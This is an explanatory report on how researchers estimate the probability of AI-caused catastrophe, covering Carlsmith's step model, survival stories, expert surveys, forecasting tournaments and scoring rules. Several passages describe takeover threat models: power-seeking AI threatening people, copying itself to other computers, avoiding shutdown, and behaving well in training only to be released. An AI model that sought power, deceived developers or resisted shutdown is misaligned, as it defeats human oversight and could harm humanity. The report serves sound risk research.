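These models multiply *conditional probabilities*, which are probabilities that one thing happens given that another already has. Suppose 30% of a traveler's first flights land late, and half of the late ones make her miss her connection. If she never misses it otherwise, she misses 30% × 50%, or 15%, of her connections. An airline has records of both numbers, but nobody has a full set of such records for AI. Some steps may still be easier to estimate than the overall risk, and people who disagree about the overall risk may find that they disagree about only one or two steps.

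### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith built the best-known model of this kind for *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The model covers one kind of disaster, in which people permanently lose control to AI systems that seek power. He set a deadline of 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

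Carlsmith's model is about what he calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make plans and carry them out, and they understand what they could do with power over people. He argues that such a system would often have a reason to seek power whatever its goal was, because money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. He calls a system misaligned if it would seek power in ways its designers didn't intend.

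| Step, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier steps are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some misaligned systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
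| 5. Their power grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its own | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for disasters that didn't fit the steps exactly. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, but he gave no new probabilities for the steps. Small changes would have been enough, since raising the first five probabilities to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, by at most 12 percentage points each, doubles the product.

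Larger disagreements change the product even more. Carlsmith gave steps 3 and 5 the lowest probabilities, at 40% each. Someone who halved both to 20% would get a total of 1.3%, while someone who raised both to 75% would get 18%. The second estimate is fourteen times the first, though neither person is being unreasonable. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the steps, his total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He admitted that even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

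### The steps that data constrain

Data partly constrain the estimates for the first two steps. Researchers can measure how quickly AI systems improve and how much companies spend on them, although extending these trends to 2070 takes judgment. They can also observe what companies choose to build. Carlsmith's main doubt about step 2 was that collections of specialized tools might do most jobs without any system that plans for itself. Companies' decisions to build AI agents for long tasks are some evidence against that.

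But new data on these two steps can't raise the total very far. If it made both of them certain and left the others unchanged, the product would be 9.9%. A much higher estimate would have to rest on higher probabilities for the last four steps, which have much less data behind them. Data on the first two could lower the total a great deal, for example if progress stopped and building APS systems before 2070 came to look impossible.

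Carlsmith bases his estimate for step 3 on how developers train AI. They select systems that behave well on some measure, without directly controlling or fully understanding the goals behind that behavior, and a system might behave well only to be released. However, he expects developers to look for such deception, and ordinary testing to reveal many other problems. These are good reasons to avoid 1% and 99%, but he could have given the same reasons for 25% or 60%.

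Rose Hadshar tried to connect Carlsmith's model to evidence in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates the model's premises as a longer list of claims. One claim is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems, and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test existing models for this knowledge. Her claims are close but not identical to his premises, so a person who accepted all her evidence would still have to judge what it implied for his 40% estimate.

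Step 4 requires damage equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to come first and thinks people might respond to them in time. He also expects some developers to be reckless and others to copy them to avoid falling behind. In the years ahead, counting accidents and watching how governments respond could provide evidence about this step, but no accident so far has come near the damage it requires.

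For step 5, whether misaligned systems would succeed, Carlsmith assumes a probability of 40%. He lists what the systems might do, such as paying or threatening people to work for them and copying themselves onto other computers. He also lists what people might do, such as recalling products or banning some systems worldwide, and points out that several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents. These lists make the conflict easier to imagine, but no one has data on who tends to win. Changing the 40% to 10% gives a total of 1.3%, and changing it to 80% gives 10.3%.

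The last step is mostly a question about values, so no measurement could settle it. If APS systems took over and went on to create a wonderful civilization, someone might not call it a catastrophe. Carlsmith gives this step 95% but says he hasn't thought about it very much. It also matters least to the total, since raising it to 100% would add less than a third of a percentage point.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

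In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He had listed six stages that Trump would need to survive and given him a 50% chance at each. Trump won the nomination the following year. One result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but the method was suspect, because a candidate strong enough to survive five stages would surely have a better than even chance at the sixth.

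Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Someone can make almost any event look improbable by listing many things that have to happen first and giving each a moderate probability. Carlsmith discusses three ways his own model might go wrong like this.

When people estimate the probability of a later step, they may fail to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. Step 5 is conditional on AI systems having already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts to stop them. Defeating humanity seems hard for an AI today, but people in that situation would have learned that their safeguards were poor, so the chance of a complete defeat should be higher than it seems now.

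People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities, so adding steps tends to lower the product. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, and twelve give 7%, even if the twelve are the same six split in half. Splitting a step shouldn't change the answer. An 80% step split into two equally likely parts should become two steps of about 89%, but few people are careful enough to make that adjustment.

Finally, a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. For example, a researcher might build an APS system out of curiosity, even if nobody had a strong incentive to build one. So if the probabilities are right, their product is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

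Carlsmith checked his figure by rewriting the argument with three steps, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%, again giving about 5%. He then restated both versions in terms of things going well instead of badly. These checks show that his numbers are consistent, but the checks aren't independent of his original estimate, because he already knew which answer he needed to match.

The fallacy is a reason to check the steps, but not to assume that the answer is too low, because some events do require many things to happen. Carlsmith notes that using fewer steps, or guessing the total directly, can hide how much has to happen. For example, a person who says 30% without listing any steps may not have noticed that they assumed a near-certain defeat at step 5.

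The same bias can also make doom look likely. Suppose someone lists six things that humanity must get right to survive, such as solving a technical problem and persuading every government to cooperate, and gives each an 80% chance. Multiplying these gives survival a 26% chance and doom 74%. If the six things were instead steps towards disaster, the same numbers would give doom only a 26% chance. The result depends on whether the model lists the steps to survival or the steps to doom, so that choice needs its own argument.

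### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity might survive instead of how AI might destroy it. They identify four ways:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying us.
- We can reliably detect and disable any that would.

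Humanity needs only one of these to work. The chance of destruction is therefore the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each of the four has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 50% × 50% × 50% × 50%, or 6.25%. An optimist who gives each a 90% chance gets 0.01%, while a pessimist who gives each 10% gets about 66%.

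The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times this optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply that ratio to survival, where the two probabilities, 34% and 99.99%, differ by a factor of about three. Their point about compounding is still right, because a ninefold difference in the probability of each of four failures becomes a 6,561-fold difference in the probability of all four.

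They think the risk is at least 5%, and that anyone who disagrees has to be very confident in some particular way of surviving. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that either scientific barriers or a ban will stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. To keep the chance of destruction below 5%, you must also be more than 75% sure that good goals or good oversight would save us if AI did become that powerful. People who have only criticized stories of doom as speculative might be uncomfortable defending that 75%.

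Cappelen and colleagues, like Carlsmith, multiply the chances of several things going badly, but the two models start from opposite assumptions, as *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) observes. In Carlsmith's model humanity survives unless every step happens, while Cappelen and colleagues assume that powerful AI destroys humanity unless something prevents it. Carlsmith's estimate is therefore too low if he has missed a route to disaster, and theirs is too high if they have missed a route to survival. They accept that there could be other ways to survive, and a fifth with a 50% chance of working when the first four had failed would halve every one of their estimates.

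The two models also cover different periods and outcomes. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, not just the years to 2070, and in their reply to critics they defend their doubts about alignment partly because so much could go wrong in that time. They count a drastic fall in population or a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices as destruction, but not AI merely taking political control. Their 6.25% therefore doesn't confirm his 5%, although the figures are close.

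### Uncertainty about each step

So far each step has had a single probability, but the people who estimate these probabilities are usually unsure of them. In 2022, Alex Bates argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that accounting for this uncertainty makes a low risk much more likely than people think.

A small example shows how. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. There are eight equally likely combinations:

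| Steps at 90% | Number of combinations | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |

The average over the eight combinations is 12.5%, the same as we get by giving each step 50%. But the chance is at most 8.1% in seven of the eight, and below 1% in four. A single low number makes the product small even when the others are high.

Bates applied this idea to a version of Carlsmith's model, using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed to study whether we are alone in the universe. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each of six steps, with no deadline, assuming that someone eventually invents human-level AI. A computer then picked one person's answer for each step at random and multiplied the six answers together, repeating this 5,000 times. About half the products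 were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or more. When he asked the same people for the total risk directly, their answers averaged 23%.

His best single estimate was 1.6%, the *geometric mean* of the products. The exact method is to convert the 5,000 products to odds, multiply the odds together, take the 5,000th root and convert the result back to a probability, but he used an approximation. A geometric mean is more sensitive to very small numbers than an ordinary mean. In the three-step example it is 3.2%, about a quarter of the ordinary mean.

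Readers objected that if the products really describe the worlds we might be living in, the chance of catastrophe is their ordinary mean. Among 8,000 worlds, 1,000 for each combination in the example, we should expect 729 catastrophes in the most dangerous group and 271 in all the others together. That is 1,000 out of 8,000, or 12.5%. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention should multiply the harm by 12.5%. If it used the geometric mean, it would plan for about 255 catastrophes instead of 1,000. Using the median, the middle value, would also be a mistake, because the median doesn't reflect how likely catastrophe is in the most dangerous worlds.

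Bates's headline figure of 1.6% was the geometric mean of his simulations, while their ordinary mean was just under 10%. The geometric mean also depended on a few extreme answers. It rose to about 7% when Bates, at a reader's request, left out the most extreme tenth of answers to each question.

Bates replied that his main point was the spread, not the 1.6%, and he is right that an average can hide useful information. In the three-step example, learning that the first step had a 10% probability would lower the chance of catastrophe from 12.5% to 2.5%, and learning that it had a 90% probability would raise it to 22.5%. He recommends spending much more on finding out whether the danger is high or low, which is good advice whichever average one prefers.

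But it's not clear that his spread describes possible worlds. Two people might both give a step 50%, one because she thinks it depends on luck, the other because he thinks it is either almost certain or almost impossible and can't tell which. The simulation treats their answers identically, although only the second person believes we may live in either a safe world or a dangerous one.

The simulation also treats the steps as independent, and Bates concedes that his method fails if they are not. Suppose that all three steps in the example depend on one fact, such as how hard it is to control intelligent machines, so that their probabilities are either all 90% or all 10%. If the two cases are equally likely, the mean chance of catastrophe is halfway between 72.9% and 0.1%, or 36.5%. That is almost three times the earlier 12.5%, even though each step still has an average probability of 50%.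 The steps may be linked in a similar way for AI, since developers who can't align their systems would probably also struggle to contain them.

### From test scores to harm

Newer research breaks the risk of smaller disasters, for which more data exist, into steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that AI companies' safety policies usually set limits on what a model can do, not on how much risk it creates. It argues for numerical predictions because a verbal forecast, such as that AI will "significantly" increase attacks, is much harder to prove wrong, so people learn little from it.

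In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Malcolm Murray and colleagues tested a way to estimate risk from AI models' results on a *benchmark*, a standard set of test problems. They divided a cyberattack into steps and looked for the one that stops most attackers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how they then showed security experts harder and harder problems from the benchmark. For each level of difficulty, they asked how likely attackers would be to complete a given step if they had an AI model that could solve problems at that level.

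Suppose, for example, that criminals attempt 100 attacks a year. Half of them get into a company's network, 5% of those reach its important computers, and 40% of those do serious damage. That makes one damaging attack a year. If the experts think a new model would raise the 5% to 20%, the estimate becomes four a year.

The benchmark score in such a model is measured, but the step from that score to the 20% is still expert opinion. Murray and colleagues say the first models have to rely heavily on experts because precedents are lacking, and they hope later models will rely on experts less. This is realistic for cyberattacks. If companies report about one damaging attack per year once criminals start using the new AI model, the experts were too pessimistic and can correct that step. The estimate could then pass the same tests as mortality tables.

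AI risk modeling is still young. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no agreement on the best methods, even though the European Union's code of practice for AI asks companies to use them. Fault trees work for reactors because engineers can list in advance most of the ways a reactor can fail, but an AI system that does many kinds of work in many places can fail in ways that nobody has listed.

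Jackson and colleagues discuss a proposal to use *Bayesian networks*, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. These can represent the kind of dependence between steps that Bates's simulation left out, and analysts can update them as test results and accident reports come in. But they require many probabilities, and experts find it hard to give even a few reliably. An event with five possible causes, each of which may or may not occur, requires 32 probabilities, one for each combination of causes.

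Jackson and colleagues focus on attacks people carry out with AI's help, such as hacking or making biological weapons, and cover only part of the risk that people lose control of AI. Estimates of these dangers could become well grounded without making anyone's p(doom) much better, because a p(doom) also depends on whether a disaster would become permanent.

### Where people disagree

Splitting the question into steps can show where estimates differ, as it did in Bates's survey. Multiplying the average answers to the six steps gave 19% for the whole group and 30% for the 14 people who considered themselves experts. Most of the difference came from one question, whether an AI that could already do a lot of damage would go on to disempower humanity. The experts gave this 76% and the whole group gave it 57%. If the experts had given the whole group's answer to that question and kept their other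 answers, their total would have been 22%.

If the two groups had seen only the totals, they might have argued about whether AI was dangerous in general. Once they know where they differ, they can discuss how people would contain a misbehaving system, and perhaps agree on what evidence would change their minds.

Splitting the question up doesn't create that evidence. Carlsmith separated step 5 from the others, but its probability was still a guess. Someone could divide it further, into whether an AI could copy itself beyond anyone's control, whether governments would notice in time, and whether they could then win. Researchers can test the first on today's systems and might learn about the second from exercises, but the third is about a conflict that has never happened. If its probability could be anything from 5% to 80%, the overall probability could vary by a factor of sixteen, even if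 every other step's probability were known exactly.

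## Surveys and forecasting tournaments

Researchers who can't measure a step in a risk model usually ask experts to estimate it. They can also skip the model and ask for the probability of catastrophe directly, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did for reactors in 1957. Thousands of people have now answered such questions about AI.

### What AI researchers answer

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that polls people who have published at leading AI conferences. Its *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round drew 2,778 replies. The group asked some of the respondents how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species, and the median answer was 5%.

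Other respondents estimated the chance that such an outcome would result from people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%. Losing control is only one way advances in AI could end in catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than catastrophe from AI in general. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent, but a few extra words about control apparently doubled the median. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

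AI Impacts ran its latest survey of researchers in December 2024 and published the results 21 months later, in September 2026. A quarter of the answers were 1% or lower, half were 10% or lower, and a quarter were 25% or higher. The median of 10% doesn't necessarily mean researchers had become more worried, since one wording of the question had already produced a median of 10% in 2023.

Other surveys cover disasters smaller than extinction. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about AI killing at least 10% of people, which most of humanity could survive. A study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published in June 2026, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see how the group answered, and can then revise. Its 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk from AI and put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 above 10% for 18 of them.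 The study's threshold for catastrophe was far below extinction.

If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be more than 85%. If a single disaster would count under all 18 headings, the chance could be little more than 10%. We can't combine the answers without knowing how the experts thought the risks were connected. But the early deadline is an advantage, because within a few years anyone can count how many of these catastrophes happened.

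### The persuasion tournament

People who fill in a survey may spend only minutes on a question, and they gain nothing from being right. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on surveys with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and 80 *superforecasters*, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organizers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead both groups to the same answers.

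In four stages, participants made their own forecasts, explained them in writing, argued with teammates and revised. The institute offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accuracy. Because it couldn't wait until 2100 to judge accuracy, it used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes combined. In the table, “catastrophe” means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and “extinction” means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

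| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. In a separate set of answers, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI was 0.225%, and it rose to 1% when they assumed human-level AI would arrive by 2070, so some of their optimism came from doubting that it would arrive by then. Both groups still gave AI the largest share when the institute asked them how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different disasters.

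Four months of argument changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' theorem requires, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their opinions, especially about distant events, where they can't soon be embarrassed by being wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk fit this account, since their forecasts were particularly extreme only at long range and they overestimated how worried other people were. But skeptics may have done the same in the other direction, since someone who says 0.1% is at least as safe from embarrassment before 2100 as someone who says 20%.

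Participants offered more ordinary explanations in comments on the institute's announcement. Some waited a week or more for replies from teammates they knew only by username, and wished they could have talked on a call. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. Another remembered people who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

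These problems can't be the whole explanation, because few of the most active participants changed their minds either. The forecasts closed on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so the tournament can't show how either group would have reacted to it.

In reciprocal scoring, participants who were good at predicting the group's forecasts gave lower probabilities of disaster, and the best fifth of superforecasters by this measure gave a median of only 0.088% for extinction from AI. Some evidence suggests that people who are good at this also make better short-range forecasts, but the method directly measures knowledge of other people's opinions. If the whole group were too complacent, a complacent person would find its forecasts easy to predict and would score highly.

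### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

In April and May 2023, members of the institute tried again with a smaller and more committed group. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. They chose people who disagreed strongly, so the two groups' median forecasts don't represent any wider population. They asked both groups whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so permanent control by machines would not have counted if humanity remained prosperous.

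Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They read, wrote, talked on video calls and learned to summarize each other's arguments well. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small change came from the discussion. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

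Both groups thought there was around a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to go far beyond human abilities much sooner than the skeptics did. Its median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the skeptics. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

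The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years and for a wider set of outcomes. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad, and the skeptics gave a 30% chance. Some skeptics considered even 1% a high risk. Reporting only the 20% and 0.12% figures would suggest that the skeptics thought AI was safe, when many of them expected serious trouble later.

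The participants then looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Skeptics would become more worried if a group found one, and the worried participants would become less so if none did. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

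Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of how much the answer to a fairly informative question would change someone's forecast. A skeptic who starts at 1% would rise to 3.4% after an event that the skeptic thinks has a 20% chance of happening, and would fall to 0.4% if it didn't happen. The rise corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. Three events with that ratio, each adding independent evidence, would bring the skeptic to about 29%, above the worried group's starting estimate. The skeptic would see only about a 1% chance of all three happening, so the two sides could converge only if events badly surprised at least one of them.

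Some of the difference came from participants' starting points. Skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. Worried participants started from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived, and were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. The weight each person gave to a starting point was an assumption.

### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether skeptics simply don't know the arguments by surveying 111 people with experience in machine learning. He had emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He asked how far they agreed with various statements rather than asking for probabilities. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are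 generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is consistent because a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

Field found two clusters of opinion among experts. Some see AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while others see it as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. Those with the first view were less familiar with ideas from AI safety, such as *instrumental convergence*, the claim, also made by Carlsmith, that power helps with almost any goal. About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name.

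Field suggests, based on this, that some skepticism comes from not having read the research. His figures support this only modestly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The correlation may also arise because worried people read more about AI safety. Field gave each participant one of four short texts, including a warning by Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention human-level AI, and none of them had a clear effect on opinions. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the skeptics who had spent 80 hours on the institute's project hardly changed their views either.

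If the gap isn't mainly due to ignorance, it could come from a conflict of values or a disagreement about the facts. Koçak, Puranam and Truong examined this in *Why They Disagree* (first released December 2025, revised September 2026) with arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many well-known AI researchers. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and find where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other.

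In a comparison of more than 9,000 pairs of arguments about existential risk, about 40% of the basic disagreements concerned causes, such as whether a system trained to be helpful would stay that way. Another 26% concerned forecasts, 19% present facts, and 11% values. For example, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, while Yampolskiy argues that extinction allows no second chance.

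The guests on one podcast are not a random sample of experts, and people may not say on air what really convinces them. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but they checked only the extraction, not the later comparison of one argument with another. Still, the result agrees with what Rosenberg and colleagues found by talking to people directly. It is fairly encouraging, because researchers can test claims about causes in a way they can't test values. Unfortunately, the forecasts that divide people most tend to take the longest to check.

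### Who answers

Most people who receive these surveys don't reply. AI Impacts got answers from about 17% of the researchers it contacted in 2022, and their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%. Suppose half of those who replied gave at least 5%. The share of all the contacted researchers who would give at least 5% could then be anywhere from 8.5%, if none of those who didn't reply would, to 91.5%, if all of them would. Statisticians call this *partial identification*, which means the data only narrow a quantity to a range. To get a single figure, we have to assume something about the people who didn't reply.

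People worried about catastrophe may be more likely to take part. The persuasion tournament recruited partly through a forum for effective altruism, a movement that seeks the best ways to do good and has long treated AI as a major danger. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked volunteers for their views on existential risk when they signed up. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. In an extreme case, a survey of 59 people due to attend a 2026 summit on existential risk, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

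Selection can also lower estimates of risk. Someone convinced that advanced AI will kill everyone may refuse to work on it, and so never publish at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. People who have spent their careers building AI also have reasons to think well of it. Superforecasters earned their title on questions about the next year or two, where forecasts of little change are usually right, so this selection may favor people who are slow to believe in unprecedented events.

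No one knows the net effect of all this. A larger survey with the same response rate wouldn't help, because it would only measure the same self-selected group more precisely. An organization could learn more by following up with a small random sample until nearly everyone in it had answered.

### What question they see

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes how AI Impacts frames its question about extinction. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public, the answers depended heavily on how the question was presented. People who answered in percentages put the risk of extinction at a median of 5%. People who answered in odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, gave 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

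We don't know how much of this came from the odds and how much from the examples. An employee of the institute thought experts and superforecasters would be less easily swayed. This is plausible, because they have more practice with probabilities and have often already thought about the question. But even a small fraction of the effect would be enough to explain the gap between 3% and 0.38%.

Experts may also copy numbers they have seen. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant, who gave 22%, suspected that others had treated the published estimates of 5% and 10% as the upper limit of respectable opinion.

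### What a crowd can know

Surveys are good evidence of what informed people believe, though question wording and response rates limit their reliability. They are evidence about AI itself only if respondents' errors are partly independent and their beliefs depend on facts about the world.

Averaging helps less when people share the same errors. If *n* people make errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, their average is as accurate as that of

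*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

people with independent errors. With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.1, that is about ten people. With a correlation of 0.5, it is two. AI researchers read the same papers, know the same famous estimates and listen to one another, so the correlation could easily be high. In the institute's follow-up project, one of the things most likely to change participants' minds was learning that their peers had changed theirs. It is sensible to listen to well-informed colleagues, but a group that does so contains fewer independent opinions than it has members.

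The confidence intervals in these studies don't account for this. In the persuasion tournament, the upper end of the 95% interval for a group's median extinction risk was only two to five times the lower end. That interval shows how precisely the institute had measured the median opinion of people like the participants. More participants would have narrowed it even if none of them knew anything about the danger.

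Survey respondents can't observe a future catastrophe the way people guessing the weight of an ox can observe the ox. They can observe progress in AI, and there is some evidence that AI researchers' beliefs respond to it. Between 2022 and 2023, while language models improved rapidly, the date by which AI Impacts' respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet their median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment stayed at 5%. That could be reasonable if AI that arrives sooner is no more dangerous. It could also mean that many people use 5% to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about".

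Answers in the tournament also depended partly on a person's general outlook. People who gave high probabilities of disaster from AI tended to give high ones for nuclear war and engineered diseases too, although the evidence about nuclear war has little to do with the evidence about AI. The most and least worried participants largely agreed about what would happen in the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions settled by mid-2025, so we can't use those results to choose between the 3% and 0.38% estimates.

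## Whether proven forecasting skill extends to extinction

In the persuasion tournament, the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters'. One way to choose between the two estimates is to trust the group with the better forecasting record. A forecaster who can't explain an estimate can still point to hundreds of earlier ones that proved accurate.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at forecasting other events carries over to extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that nobody should believe someone who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land on Earth within a year, even if that person has an excellent record of predicting elections.

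### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. If it rains on 30% of days in a city, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't tell anyone when to carry an umbrella. A *scoring rule* is a formula for grading each forecast once the outcome is known, and a calibrated forecaster who can also tell wet days from dry ones gets a better grade.

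The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of an 80% chance of rain scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, if it rains, and 0.8², or 0.64, if it stays dry.

The *logarithmic score* depends on the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. We can write it as a penalty, the natural logarithm of that probability with the minus sign removed. The same forecast has a penalty of 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it stays dry.

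Under both rules, forecasters expect to do best by saying what they believe. A forecaster who believes there is an 80% chance of rain and says so expects a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. If she says 100% to sound decisive, she expects 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.2, which is worse.

The rules differ most on rare events. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it one in a million, their Brier scores are both close to 1, but their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 13.8. A forecaster who gave it 0% receives an infinite logarithmic penalty, which no later forecasts can offset.

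Narayanan and Kapoor are not quite right that this asymmetry encourages forecasters who are unsure about a risk to report the high end of their range, and one of their own footnotes implies as much. A person who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, 5.05%. That doesn't exaggerate the risk, because among 2,000 such risks, half of each kind, we should expect 1 disaster from the safer half and 100 from the other, and 101 is 5.05% of 2,000.

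### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

A more serious objection, from Narayanan and Kapoor, is that a forecaster could inflate small probabilities for a whole career without anyone noticing. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. F is the better forecaster, but how many forecasts would each have to make before F had a 95% chance of the better score?

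G's forecast is off on only one question in a hundred, and never by more than one percentage point. If ε is G's minimum forecast, 0.01, then F's average advantage per question is of order ε², or roughly one in 10,000, under the logarithmic score and ε³, or roughly one in a million, under the Brier score. Luck changes the scores by much more than this. Averaging over more questions reduces the effect of luck, but only in proportion to the square root of their number, so detecting an advantage ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many forecasts. The number required is therefore of order 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million, under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "empirically undetectable".

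These figures assume that F and G answer different questions. Much of the luck then comes from which questions each gets, since anyone will score better on whether the sun will rise than on a coin toss. A tournament can instead give everyone the same questions. F and G then get identical scores wherever their forecasts agree, so the luck on those questions cancels out.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider this case, so the following calculation is original to this report. It uses the logarithmic score and starts with only those questions whose true probability is below 1%. Suppose the true probability is 0.5%. If the event doesn't happen, G's penalty is about 0.005 higher than F's. If it does happen, G's penalty is 0.69 lower, because G gave it a higher probability. On average, F's penalty is 0.0015 lower than G's.

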